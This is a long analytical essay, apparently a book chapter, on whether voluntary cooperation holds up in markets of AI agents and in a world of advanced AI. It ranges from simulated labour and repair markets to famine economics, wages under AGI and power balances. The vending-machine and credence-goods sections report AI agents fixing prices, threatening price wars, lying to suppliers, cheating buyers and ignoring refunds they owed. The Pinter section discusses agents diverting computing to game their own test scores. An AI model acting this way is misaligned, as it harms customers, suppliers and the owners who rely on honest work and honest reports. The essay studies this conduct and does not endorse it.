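Bargaining over a used bike mostly divides a fixed gain between buyer and seller. Trade can increase the total gain when agents have different skills, because each can take the tasks it does most efficiently. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) tested this in a simulated labour market with 25 agents. Each agent ran on one of five mostly small models and had one of five specialities, such as coding or data science. An agent that received a task auctioned it to the others. The winner was guaranteed half its bid, and the agent that posted the task decided how much of the other half to pay after reviewing the work.

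Agents that traded tasks generated 1.58 times as much surplus per completed task (the value of the work minus the cost of the computing) as agents that did all their own. Wealth was also more evenly spread. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one party has nearly everything, was 0.33 with trade and 0.42 without it. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson would predict this kind of result. However, every six rounds the market replaced its poorest agent with a copy of its richest, so the finding about inequality may not carry over to people.

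Agents paid less than 95% of the winning bid for 14% of the tasks that met an objective standard of adequacy. They could recognise excellent work and obvious failures, but what they paid for mediocre work had little to do with its quality. Agents that paid more fully tended to finish richer. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the market pushing bad payers aside, but richer agents may instead have been more willing to pay in full.

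More transparency and more competition, both standard remedies for human markets, did not help here. When agents could see which company's model they were dealing with, they traded mostly with others of the same kind, and neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved as expected. When the researchers replaced failing agents six times as fast, both quality and wealth fell. These results come from only one simulated market.

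### Sellers who know more than their customers

Suppose Erin's car won't start, and only the mechanic knows whether it needs a big repair or a small one. He could do the small repair, charge for the big one and leave her with a car that still won't start. Economists call services like this credence goods, because the customer has to take the seller's word for what she needs. Medicine and legal advice are other examples.

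Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such a market with four sellers and four buyers, all run by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. A buyer's problem was equally likely to be big or small. Sellers could do a big repair, which cost them 6 and fixed either problem, or a small one, which cost them 2 and fixed only small problems. A fixed problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed out of the market got 1.6.

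In a single round with no rules, sellers given no objective asked an average of about 8 for the big repair, and they always planned to do the small repair and charge for the big one. A buyer who accepted would have had an even chance of a fix worth 10, for an expected loss of 3 (5 − 8 = −3), and every buyer declined to trade. When a liability rule forced sellers to fix the problem, every buyer traded. Sellers still charged for big repairs they hadn't done, but at a price of 8 a buyer was sure to gain 2.

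Most of the cheating continued when the same agents met for 16 rounds, although repetition is supposed to encourage honesty, as it did in Axelrod's tournaments. Prices did fall, and nearly all the buyers began to trade. Erlei and Meub also varied whether buyers could recognise sellers who had let them down before. The table gives the four buyers' combined earnings over the 16 rounds.

| What the sellers were told to want | Sellers anonymous | Sellers recognisable |
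|---|---|---|
| As much money as possible for themselves | $160 | $55 |
| Nothing in particular | $103 | $184 |

If the buyers had never traded, they would have earned about $102. In the top right cell, they kept trading and earned about half that. They could refuse in every round and could see their past losses, so premise 2 fails here even though premise 1 holds. The buyers seem to have looked at whether the price was low and ignored what the seller stood to gain by cheating. The game had a known last round, which in theory gives a selfish seller no reason to protect a reputation, but that doesn't explain why buyers kept returning at a loss.

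Giving sellers a different goal did make them honest. When told to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or only about the total payoff, they almost stopped leaving big problems unfixed, and total earnings rose to between $340 and $350. Sellers who cared about the total set prices so low that they lost money, which no real business could keep doing. A liability rule avoids that problem, but it requires someone to check whether the repair worked, and that kind of check is often impossible for advice or medical care.

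### Cartels at the vending machine

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the company Andon Labs, an AI model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It must find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can trade with each other, but each still gets its own score.

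Agents had begun fixing prices by early 2026, when Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in the Arena. Inc. Russia describes a more elaborate case from July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed to its two rivals that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when the wholesale price was $1.50. Once they had agreed, it cut its price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so Opus 5 cut its price to $2.14 too. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to penalise Opus 5.

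The truce broke down because it was a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine. At $2.15, three machines each sell 30 bottles and make $19.50 in profit. A machine that drops its price to $2.14 sells all 90 and makes $57.60. Once the others match it, each makes $19.20 and has a reason to cut its price by another cent.

This is good news for the customers. A price cartel is a voluntary agreement that benefits everyone who joins it, but the customers who pay for it are outside the agreement, so it violates premise 3. Customers lose more the longer the sellers keep their promises. The contracts, reputation and escrow that *Gaming the Future* recommends would help a cartel just as much as they help an ordinary sale, so someone has to decide which agreements the system will enforce.

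Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games that month and broke 11 of its agreements with rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke one. Opus 5 also offered to resell goods to its rivals at a discount if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them, and threatened price wars if they refused. It never lied outright to customers, but it deliberately ignored some who were owed refunds. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 finished the Arena round with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

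In the next round of tests, the models colluded less but lied plenty. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three models the company tested in September. Each model played six games alone and four in the Arena.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
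| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

None of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. But all three lied to suppliers. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its written reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one game, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

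Honest models have also done well. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) bases this account on Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, but Andon Labs also cites GPT-5.5 as a model that scored well without misconduct. In September, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average of any model playing alone, $15,515, and never lied.

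So a model doesn't need to lie to succeed in this market, but lying isn't much of a handicap either. GPT-6 Sol came within 7% of Astra's score while lying, and won three of its four Arena games. If competition reliably punished dishonesty, GPT-6 Sol should have done worse. All of these models could also have earned much more by running the vending machine better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in a year, about four times Astra's balance.

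### How far the instructions explain the conduct

The vending agents could be defended on the grounds that they did what they were told. BusinessDay's *Claude Opus 4.6 outperforms peers in business simulation* reports that the model was instructed to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. The prompt that Andon Labs publishes with the benchmark is a little milder, making profit the agent's primary goal and stating that the agent will be "judged solely" on its balance after a year. Friedman wanted executives to make money within the law and ethical custom, but an agent's bank balance doesn't show whether it did so.

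The instructions can't fully explain this behavior, because models given the same job behaved very differently. Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena game, while its successor turned them down about thirty times. GPT-6 Sol lied, but Astra, from the same company, never did. Newer models haven't always behaved better. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.8 as a step in the right direction and the model that followed it, Claude Fable 5, as a step back towards earlier, more deceptive models. These differences presumably come from training.

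Agents have also misbehaved without encouragement. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes an experiment in which AI agents bid against each other in eight-round auctions and could exchange messages. All the models tested used the messages to form cartels, although no prompt suggested it. The GPT-5.1 sellers in Erlei and Meub's one-round market cheated as consistently when given no objective as when told to maximise their own payoff. However, those sellers did have a general instruction to find a strategy for playing the game, which may have nudged them towards treating the buyers as opponents.

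Telling agents to behave well has had mixed results. It nearly eliminated cheating in Erlei and Meub's market, but in Liu and colleagues' labour market, instructions to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce underpayment. These results are compatible if the cheating and the underpayment had different causes. The GPT-5.1 sellers knew exactly what the buyer needed and chose to withhold it, so giving them a new goal could change that choice. Some of the underpaying agents couldn't tell how good the work was, and an honest agent with poor judgement will still pay the wrong amount. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether it sold items or what it paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their owners' higher asking prices.

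The vending agents also knew that they were in a simulation, and lying to an imaginary supplier may be no worse than bluffing at poker. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Inc. Russia that this isn't enough to dismiss the results. He argued that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can. The company also tests agents outside simulations, and it based parts of Vending-Bench 2 on lessons from its own real vending machines. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. In early results, a Santa-themed business had made four sales and lost $177, and one selling funeral programmes had made two sales and lost $503. These businesses are too small to show much about whether the agents would cheat real customers for large sums.

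For now, companies will probably keep telling agents to make money, and the agents' conduct will probably depend heavily on which model a company picks. A company whose model lies successfully to suppliers has no financial reason to switch to an honest model that earns the same.

### Whether prices can discipline AI agents

The vending agents cheated other people to make money for their owner. An agent might also cheat its owner. For example, a coding agent could spend its computing time passing the tests that measure its performance, without producing working software. The owner loses income each time this happens, so one might hope that market prices would limit it.

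Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies this hope mathematically. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, imagines many identical firms, each with computing capacity A. An AI agent diverts an amount b of it to an unauthorised task and leaves A − b for useful work. It chooses b to maximise

m × Π(A − b) + f(b),

where Π is the firm's profit and f(b) is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task, such as a test score. Diversion anywhere also raises the risk of a common loss that hits every firm, and m is the fraction of income that people can expect to keep once they allow for that risk. If a common loss has probability q and would leave a fraction ρ of output intact, then m = 1 − q + ρq.

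Diversion then has two opposing effects on the agent's incentives. When agents divert capacity, useful AI work becomes scarce. Firms need fewer workers to go with it, so wages fall and each remaining unit of useful AI work becomes more profitable. Since the agent places some value on profit, it has a reason to divert less. But diversion also raises the probability of a common loss, which lowers m. The loss would reduce the firm's income but not the agent's test score, so useful work becomes less attractive by comparison and the agent diverts more.

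If the second force is strong enough, the economy can settle in either of two states. The example below uses invented numbers and leaves out some of the model's detail. In it, a common loss would destroy half of output.

| | Little diversion | Heavy diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from a unit of useful work | 100 | 110 |
| Probability of a common loss | 10% | 80% |
| Fraction of income kept on average (m) | 0.95 | 0.60 |
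| Value of useful work to the agent | 95 | 66 |
| Value of the unauthorised task to the agent | 70 | 70 |

In the first column, each agent values useful work more than the unauthorised task, so diversion and risk stay low. In the second, each agent values the unauthorised task more, so both stay high. Each state sustains itself, but people are much better off in the first. If scarcity had raised the profit from useful work to 130 instead of 110, useful work would have been worth 78 to the agent in the second column, and heavy diversion would not have lasted. Prices cannot influence an agent that places no value on profit.

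Firms in this model can also build too much AI capacity. A firm that adds capacity takes wages and the common risk as given, although both change when every firm does the same. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, so agents have less reason to do it. The extra diversion raises the risk of a common loss, which encourages more diversion. The risk is also harmful in itself, and this harm is an externality like the quarry's dust. Under the conditions that Pinter sets out, people would be better off if all firms cut capacity slightly, but no firm gains by cutting alone.

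This conclusion can reverse when there is more than one industry. Suppose consumers use software and devices together, and AI agents help make both. Adding AI capacity to the device industry makes devices plentiful and software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises. Software agents then have more reason to do useful work, and in Pinter's example total diversion falls. Here the market builds too little capacity in one industry. A tax on AI capacity could therefore help in one industry and harm the other, so a government would need to know which industry to tax.

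Similarly, if every firm spends more on verifying the agents' work, useful work increases and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and undoes part of the benefit. Shifting money from new capacity to verification can work better, because it can cut diversion and risk without reducing useful output.

To estimate the magnitudes, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values for the one-industry version. Their central estimates imply a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion, and the common risk barely increases that diversion. Pinter qualifies this result with "for now", and more pessimistic values imply much larger losses. The estimates offer only mild reassurance because they are informed guesses by the kind of system whose reliability is in question. Better figures would require measuring how much computing real agents divert and how strongly they respond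 to profit.

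## People with little to offer in exchange

The AI agents in these markets all began with something to trade, such as a used bike or $500. Premise 4 is that everyone in a world of voluntary cooperation also has something to trade, or can live tolerably without making any deal. The premise can fail even if everybody keeps their promises and nobody takes anything by force, and its best-documented failures are famines.

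### Hunger in Bengal

In *Poverty and Famines*, Sen (1981) explained famine by starting with what each person owned, rather than with the food supply, the usual starting point. A person's endowment might include land, savings or just the ability to work. Their "exchange entitlement" is everything they could get for that endowment through trade or production, plus any state benefits. People face starvation when they can't get enough food in any of these ways. This can happen even when the harvest is unchanged, if wages fall behind prices or richer buyers bid up the price of food.

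Sen's main example is the Bengal famine of 1943. The official inquiry estimated that about 1.5 million people died and blamed a serious shortage of rice. Using the inquiry's own method, Sen estimated about 3 million deaths. He also found that the rice supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% above that of 1941, when there was no famine. After adding wheat and allowing for population growth, he still found about 9% more grain per person than in 1941.

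The amount of rice that a day's work could buy had collapsed. In December 1941, an unskilled farm labourer near Bolpur earned 0.37 rupees a day, and rice cost 0.14 rupees a seer (about two pounds), so a day's wage bought 2.6 seers. By May 1943, the wage had risen to 0.50 rupees, but the price of rice had risen to 0.78, so a day's wage bought about 0.6 seers. Barbers fared even worse. That summer, a haircut bought less than a fifth as much rice as in December 1941.

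A survey of 386 villages shows who suffered most.

| Main occupation | Families who became destitute, January 1943 to May 1944 |
|---|---|
| Farming their own or rented land | 1.3% |
| Crafts | 3.8% |
| Farm labour for wages | 4.6% |
| Transport | 6.0% |
| Fishing | 9.6% |

Sharecroppers, who farm someone else's land for a share of the crop, were often as poor as farm labourers in normal times. But they received rice, which they could eat whatever its price, while labourers, barbers and fishermen had to buy it.

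Sen traced the rise in prices largely to the war. The government printed money to pay for military construction, and people with jobs in the war economy could afford more food. Employers and officials in Calcutta guaranteed cheap supplies to more than a million workers and their dependants. Farmers and traders held rice back because they expected its price to keep rising. Hayek admired how a higher price for tin leads its users to economise. A higher price for rice does the same, but a labourer with no savings can economise only by eating less.

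Bengal was not a free market, and a defender of voluntary cooperation could fairly blame governments for much of what happened. Other provinces banned exports of rice. The authorities removed boats from the rivers in case the Japanese invaded, which helps explain why fishing families did so badly. But the labourers near Bolpur did not have to be robbed or deceived to go hungry. Their employers paid the agreed wage and the shops charged the going price.

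In *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (2010), the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda disputes the claim that there was enough food. He points out that even a normal harvest gave an adult man less than 2,000 calories a day, so a modest shortfall could do great harm. In August 1943, 2,850 officers spent two days searching about 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah for hoarded food, and found practically none, according to a confidential government memorandum. Prices also fell less after the next harvest than they would have if hoarders had been releasing a lot of rice. Ó Gráda concludes that there was a real shortage and that officials knew about it, but the war cabinet in London would not divert enough ships to relieve it.

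One of his findings supports Sen. Nearly two-thirds of the additional deaths between mid-1943 and mid-1944 were in the east of the province, although the cyclone and the crop disease had mostly struck the west. Across 24 districts, the size of the fall in the harvest explained little of the rise in deaths. The eastern districts usually relied on rice from elsewhere, and at the height of the famine the market failed to bring them enough.

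The searches are hard to reconcile with the idea that Bengal had plenty of food. But premise 4 fails on either account of the famine. Whether a poor harvest or a wartime boom raised the price of rice, the people in most danger were those whose work no longer bought enough of it. Sen thought that rich countries avoid famine because of social security, not because their people are rich on average. Without it, he expected that unemployment in Britain and America at the time he was writing would have led to widespread starvation. In the terms of premise 4, many people in rich countries have nothing they can sell for a time, and social security is the tolerable outside option that keeps them alive.

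### A fair bargain among those who can contribute

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that self-interested people would agree to treat one another fairly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he belongs to a tradition that goes back to Thomas Hobbes, in which moral rules are terms people accept for their own benefit. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he proposed a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation.

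Suppose Alice and Bob can produce 5 points each alone, or 20 in total if they work together. Neither could claim more than 15, because the other would refuse to accept less than 5. If Alice gets 12 and Bob gets 8, Alice has given up 3 of the 10 points she could have gained, or 30%, and Bob has given up 70%. Gauthier's rule makes the largest of these percentages as small as possible, so here each gets 10 points and gives up 50%. This is a much stricter standard than Pareto improvement. It would set the price of the drowning swimmer's rescue at 5,005, whereas the boat owner might otherwise have got 9,900.

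Now suppose Carol can produce only 1 and needs 3 to live. She has no skill that would help Alice and Bob produce more than 20. She adds no gains to divide, so a rule for dividing gains gives her nothing. Gauthier's starting point forbids Alice and Bob to enrich themselves by making her worse off, but it doesn't oblige them to share. He openly accepted this consequence, holding that a morality based on mutual advantage doesn't cover animals, the unborn or people with severe disabilities from birth. He thought elderly people were different because they had earned their care by working earlier in life.

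Gauthier's defenders point out that the agreement is imaginary, so Carol doesn't need to be able to sign anything. This justifies including a patient in a coma who will recover and go back to work, but not Carol, because the others would gain nothing from her even in an imaginary agreement. A better reply is that Alice and Bob might have an accident themselves, so they would want a rule that supports people who can't work. That gives self-interested people a reason to insure one another against bad luck that hasn't happened yet, but no selfish reason to insure people who everyone already knows will never have anything to offer.

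The encyclopedia contrasts Gauthier's tradition with one derived from Immanuel Kant, in which people must be able to justify moral principles to each person. Carol counts in that tradition whether or not she is useful. But including her for that reason means giving up the idea that self-interested agreement is enough, and that idea was much of the appeal of voluntary cooperation.

### Children and people not yet born

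Everyone begins life in Carol's position. Small children can't work, sign a contract or turn down a bad offer, so adults make deals for them. This usually goes well because most parents love their children and don't need anything in exchange. But children still depend on what their parents can sell. After the main earner in a family died, some Bengali women with children to support took up husking rice, which was easy work to get but badly paid, and later became destitute. Ó Gráda notes that sales of girls and women were widespread by July 1943.

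Children may grow up to help their parents, but people who will live 200 years from now can never do anything for anyone alive today. Gauthier's answer was that generations overlap, so each one cooperates with the next in a chain that runs through all of history. This gives people a reason to look after what their own children will need. It gives them less reason to prevent a harm that stays hidden for two centuries, such as a slow leak from buried waste, because nobody who bears the harm will ever meet anyone who caused it.

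Markets also give owners some reason to think ahead. A forest sells for more if it will still produce timber in 50 years, so an owner who plans to sell it soon may still take care of it. Over longer periods, interest rates weaken this motive. At 5% a year, losing $1 million in 200 years is equivalent to losing about $58 today, so an owner who cares only about money would spend no more than $58 now to prevent it.

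It is also unclear whether a policy can make future people worse off if it changes who is born. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a society that uses up its resources to live better for a couple of centuries, after which life gets worse. The policy changes whom people meet and when they have children, and so eventually who is born. The people living in the worse period would never have existed under a more careful policy, so if their lives are still worth living, the policy hasn't made them worse off. Since everyone alive at the start prefers it, the policy counts as a Pareto improvement. Parfit still thought it was objectionable, which suggests that a standard based on each person's gains and losses leaves something out.

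### What a person can earn alongside a machine

Most adults today can sell their labor. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson think people could keep trading with AI systems that outperform them at everything, because of comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage at a task if they give up less of something else to do it than a trading partner would.

Suppose an AI can write 1,000 reports or cook 100 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up ten reports for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report. If they trade five reports for each meal, both gain. The AI gives up five reports for a meal instead of ten, and the person spends half an hour cooking to get five reports that would have taken them five hours to write.

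This shows that a deal is worth making, but not that the person can live on the earnings. Suppose people can rent the AI for $10 an hour and it can cook a meal for 10 cents. Nobody will pay a person more than that to cook one, so a person who cooks two meals an hour earns at most 20 cents. Writing reports would bring in even less, at one cent an hour. If the AI instead rents for $1,000 an hour, and its abilities and the person's stay the same, having it cook a meal costs $10 and the person can earn up to $20 an hour.

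Cheap AI also makes meals cheaper, but not by enough to cancel out the low wage. If labour were the only cost, an hour's pay would buy two meals in either case, but meals also need ingredients, and those need land and energy.

| | AI rents for $10 an hour | AI rents for $1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Most a person can earn in an hour | 20 cents | $20 |
| Price of a meal with 50 cents of ingredients | 60 cents | $10.50 |
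| Work needed to buy that meal | 3 hours | 32 minutes |
| Price of a meal with $2 of ingredients | $2.10 | $12 |
| Work needed to buy that meal | 10.5 hours | 36 minutes |

In the first column, someone who needs three meals a day has to work nine hours a day to earn them when ingredients cost 50 cents. When ingredients cost $2, earning three meals would take more than 31 hours of work a day, so the person can't survive on wages. Yet comparative advantage holds, and each sale still benefits both sides.

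The rental price depends on how scarce computing power is relative to demand. An AI that writes 1,000 reports an hour is worth $1,000 an hour if each report sells for $1. If firms can build more machines for much less than that, they will, and the extra reports will push down the price of each report. Once a report sells for one cent, an hour of the AI's time is worth $10.

### Wages below subsistence

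Matthew Barnett, who wrote for the research group Epoch AI, developed this argument for a whole economy. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers at every task. He begins with a standard formula for a country's output, Y:

Y = A × L^a × K^b.

L is the amount of labour, K is the amount of capital, such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to labour and capital. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is

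a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b.

Since a is less than 1, the wage falls as labour increases. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, and AGI makes the supply of labour 100 times larger. If nothing else changes, wages fall to about 16% of their former level. If capital also grows 100-fold, they recover completely. But output also depends on things that investment can't create, such as land. Suppose land has an exponent of 0.1, leaving b at 0.3. Then wages settle at about 63% of their former level after capital has grown 100-fold, and technology has to improve by nearly 60% to restore them.

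Barnett thinks technology may well improve fast enough for many years, since AGI would speed up research, but he doubts it can do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, the growing number of AI workers will push wages down again, as population growth did for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution.

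In those days, wages could not stay below what workers needed to survive, because workers died and the shortage of labour raised pay again. AI workers would remove this limit, because they could work for whatever it cost to run them. They might also compete with people for the resources needed to produce food. If land were worth more for running computers than for growing crops, food could become too expensive for human workers. This would resemble the situation in Bengal, where labourers had to compete for food with buyers who had more money.

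Barnett guesses that there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The formula doesn't supply these estimates. He is still broadly optimistic, because people could live comfortably on investments, government benefits or charity even if their labour were worth almost nothing. If he is right, premise 4 will come to depend on its second half. People will need an outside option that doesn't rely on their work, such as a basic income or a share in the machines, and someone will have to provide it.

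### Horses and orangutans

People fear that AI will replace workers as engines replaced horses. Europe now has about a tenth as many horses as it did in 1890. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) argues that humans are in a much better position than horses were, for three reasons.

Tabarrok first argues that horses and engines were close to perfect substitutes, because engines were better by about the same factor at every task. AI's advantage over people varies widely between tasks, so the two can specialise. Even workers with and without college degrees are far from perfect substitutes for each other. But imperfect substitutes can still be very badly paid. In the cooking example, the AI is 1,000 times as good as a person at reports and only 50 times as good at meals, and the person may still earn no more than 20 cents an hour. Tabarrok acknowledges that although more AI lets people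 produce more, the price of what they produce may fall faster than their output rises.

He also points out that people can use new technology, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. Farmers still make money although food has become much cheaper, because each of them grows so much more of it. They benefited from the tractor because it needed a driver. Suppose a new oven lets a person cook 20 meals an hour instead of two. If only people can use it, their maximum wage rises from 20 cents an hour to $2. If the AI can use it too and now cooks 1,000 meals an hour, each meal needs only one cent of AI time, and the person still earns at most 20 cents an hour. In this example, new technology helps human workers only if it raises their productivity more than it raises the machines'.

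Tabarrok's remaining reason is that people own the AIs and will spend much of their new wealth on things that other people make. Search engines have made office workers more productive, but people spend little of the gains on searching and more on restaurants and health care. Some buyers will also pay extra for a handmade table or a human waiter. This seems to be the best of the three arguments, because no machine, however cheap, can replace a person when buyers specifically want a person. It gives the most hope to people who can supply what the owners of AI want. Someone who owns no AI and lives far from any rich customers could still be left out.

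The reader who argued that people make systematic mistakes in their dealings with AI also wrote, under the AI chapter of *Gaming the Future*, that voluntary interaction has been good for humans but not for orangutans, who take little part in human society. Orangutans are good at things that people aren't, but they contribute nothing to the human economy. Similarly, the best chess player in the world is a computer alone, because a human partner would have nothing to add.

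The chess example is weaker than it looks because it concerns a single task, while comparative advantage is about how traders with limited time divide several tasks. Human chess players also still earn money, because audiences like to watch them. But the orangutan example shows that the cooking example left out the effort of hiring someone. Hiring an orangutan would take far more effort than its work was worth.

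In an hour, the person cooks two meals, which would take the AI 72 seconds. If explaining the order, checking the food and arranging the payment take the AI more than 72 seconds for each hour of the person's work, the AI is better off cooking the meals itself. A higher rental price doesn't help, because it makes the AI's supervision more expensive in the same proportion as its cooking. A simpler program or another person might do the supervising instead, but as AI gets faster, dealing with a human will have to take less and less time to be worthwhile. People must therefore contribute more to an AI's goals than the AI gives up by cooperating with them, whereas Duettmann, Miller and Peterson ask only that people contribute something.

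Unlike orangutans, humans can own property. When a company buys forest in Borneo from a willing seller and clears it to grow palm oil, the orangutans living there lose their home without being party to the deal, because the law doesn't treat any of the land as theirs. People who own land, power stations or shares in AI companies would have something to trade even if their labour were worthless, as long as nobody took it from them. People who own only their ability to work would then be closer to the orangutans' position.

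### Short of chips or short of energy

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that AIs would gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. This works in the long run only if people still have something that AIs want. Salib and Goldstein think that human labour could keep its value for a long time.

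They expect people to remain better than AI at some tasks for longer than many observers think, because training data may be scarce in some fields and human hands may be better than robots' for delicate work. But they expect this advantage to end eventually. After that, their case rests on comparative advantage, which they illustrate with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do them in an hour. The accountant's pay depends on the value of the lawyer's time. If the lawyer earned only $20 an hour, doing her own taxes would cost her $10, so she would pay an accountant no more than that.

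An AI can copy itself, so it is unlikely to run short of time as a lawyer does. Salib and Goldstein think it might run short of computer chips or energy, and that people's prospects depend on which. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it has reason to use all of them to search for primes, and it may pay people well to maintain its servers. People don't need chips to live, so it can pay them in things it can easily provide, such as energy or the formula for a vaccine.

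The result changes greatly if the AI is short of energy. Suppose a robot uses 1 unit of energy to maintain the servers for a day, while a human worker needs 5 units for food and heating. Employing a human instead of a robot then uses 4 extra units a day that the AI could have used to find primes. Salib and Goldstein accept that people would then have no comparative advantage, and that the AI would have a strong motive to take the energy supply for itself.

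Salib and Goldstein disagree with Barnett less than it seems. All three think that people do badly if AI becomes limited by something people also need. Barnett expects this in the long run, when land and energy are the main limits. A shortage of chips could protect human wages before then, but it may not last, because high chip prices encourage companies to make more. Each new chip also needs electricity, so if production keeps growing, a shortage of chips could turn into a shortage of energy.

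Salib and Goldstein mention another force that could support wages. When machines make some goods very cheaply, people tend to spend a larger share of their income on whatever still needs slow human work. This is how farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of the American economy during the twentieth century, even as their output grew. The same shift could make the remaining human jobs quite well paid, as long as there are still tasks AI can't do cheaply.

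### Fewer jobs for young workers

AI can already do much of the work in some occupations, so economists can look for early effects on employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to follow Americans aged 22 to 25. After allowing for changes that affected a whole company, they found that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13% relative to less exposed ones. The rise in American interest rates in 2022 and 2023 can't easily explain this drop, though it may have affected some jobs within a company more than others. Pay changed much less than employment, so there was little sign of the falling wages that Barnett predicts.

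We can't infer from the study what will happen when AI can do nearly every job, because it covers a period when people still had plenty of other work to turn to, as they did when workers recovered from earlier technologies. Its figures also count jobs, not how well people live. A graduate who would once have become a junior analyst and now works in a warehouse still counts as employed. To find out whether premise 4 is weakening, researchers would have to track what such people can buy with their pay, especially food and housing, including in countries where the state gives no help to people who lose their jobs.

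## Whether the strong keep trading when they could take

People whose labour is worth little could still live off land or shares, as long as nobody takes those from them. Premise 5 is that no one becomes able to take instead of trade. Taken literally, this has never been true, because any army can take what a village owns. A looser version is that those who could take usually gain more by trading. That has often been true among people, and whether it stays true depends on what the weaker side can offer and how much an attacker would lose.

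### Fear of attack and a rule against force

Some attacks come from fear and have little to do with greed. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar may only want to leave, and the householder may be happy to let him. But each may fire because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson call this a Hobbesian trap, after Thomas Hobbes, who expected constant fighting wherever no government kept the peace.

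They think the prospect of an AI able to take over the world could create such a trap between nuclear powers, since each would have a reason to strike first. Even if nobody could ever build such an AI, the belief that it was possible could start a war.

The solution Duettmann, Miller and Peterson propose relies on another of Schelling's ideas. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two hadn't arranged it, and many picked Grand Central Station at noon. A focal point, or Schelling point, is a choice like this that people make because they expect each other to make it. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson hope that dealing only by consent can become one for humans and machines. They compare it to a natural language, which people keep using because everyone around them does.

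The comparison with language makes the rule against force look more secure than it is. Someone who invents a private language only makes himself hard to understand, but someone who breaks a rule against force may gain his neighbour's land. The three writers therefore add a second condition, that the world be multipolar, meaning that no single actor can overpower all the others combined. Each actor then has more to gain from the others' cooperation than from provoking them. Foresight Institute's *What to Expect From This Game*, the book's overview chapter, also calls for the parties to monitor one another, much as citizens already use phone cameras to monitor the police. It warns that checks on American power are weakening and that China's government faces almost none.

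They say that under these conditions we need not worry about what AI systems want. But the weaker actors restrain a strong one only if they act together. Suppose one actor has a strength of 30 and seven others have 10 each. Together the seven could easily defeat it, but each would rather leave the fighting to the other six. If the strong actor attacks them one at a time and absorbs their strength, after three conquests it has 60 against the remaining four's 40.

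The goals of AI systems also affect how many actors there are. Salib and Goldstein point out that millions of copies of one AI are best thought of as a single decision-maker if they share a goal and can coordinate. A thousand companies that all run the same model might therefore look like a multipolar world without being one. We need to know about the machines' goals to tell whether the condition holds, even though the condition was supposed to let us avoid that question.

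### A prisoner's dilemma between people and AI

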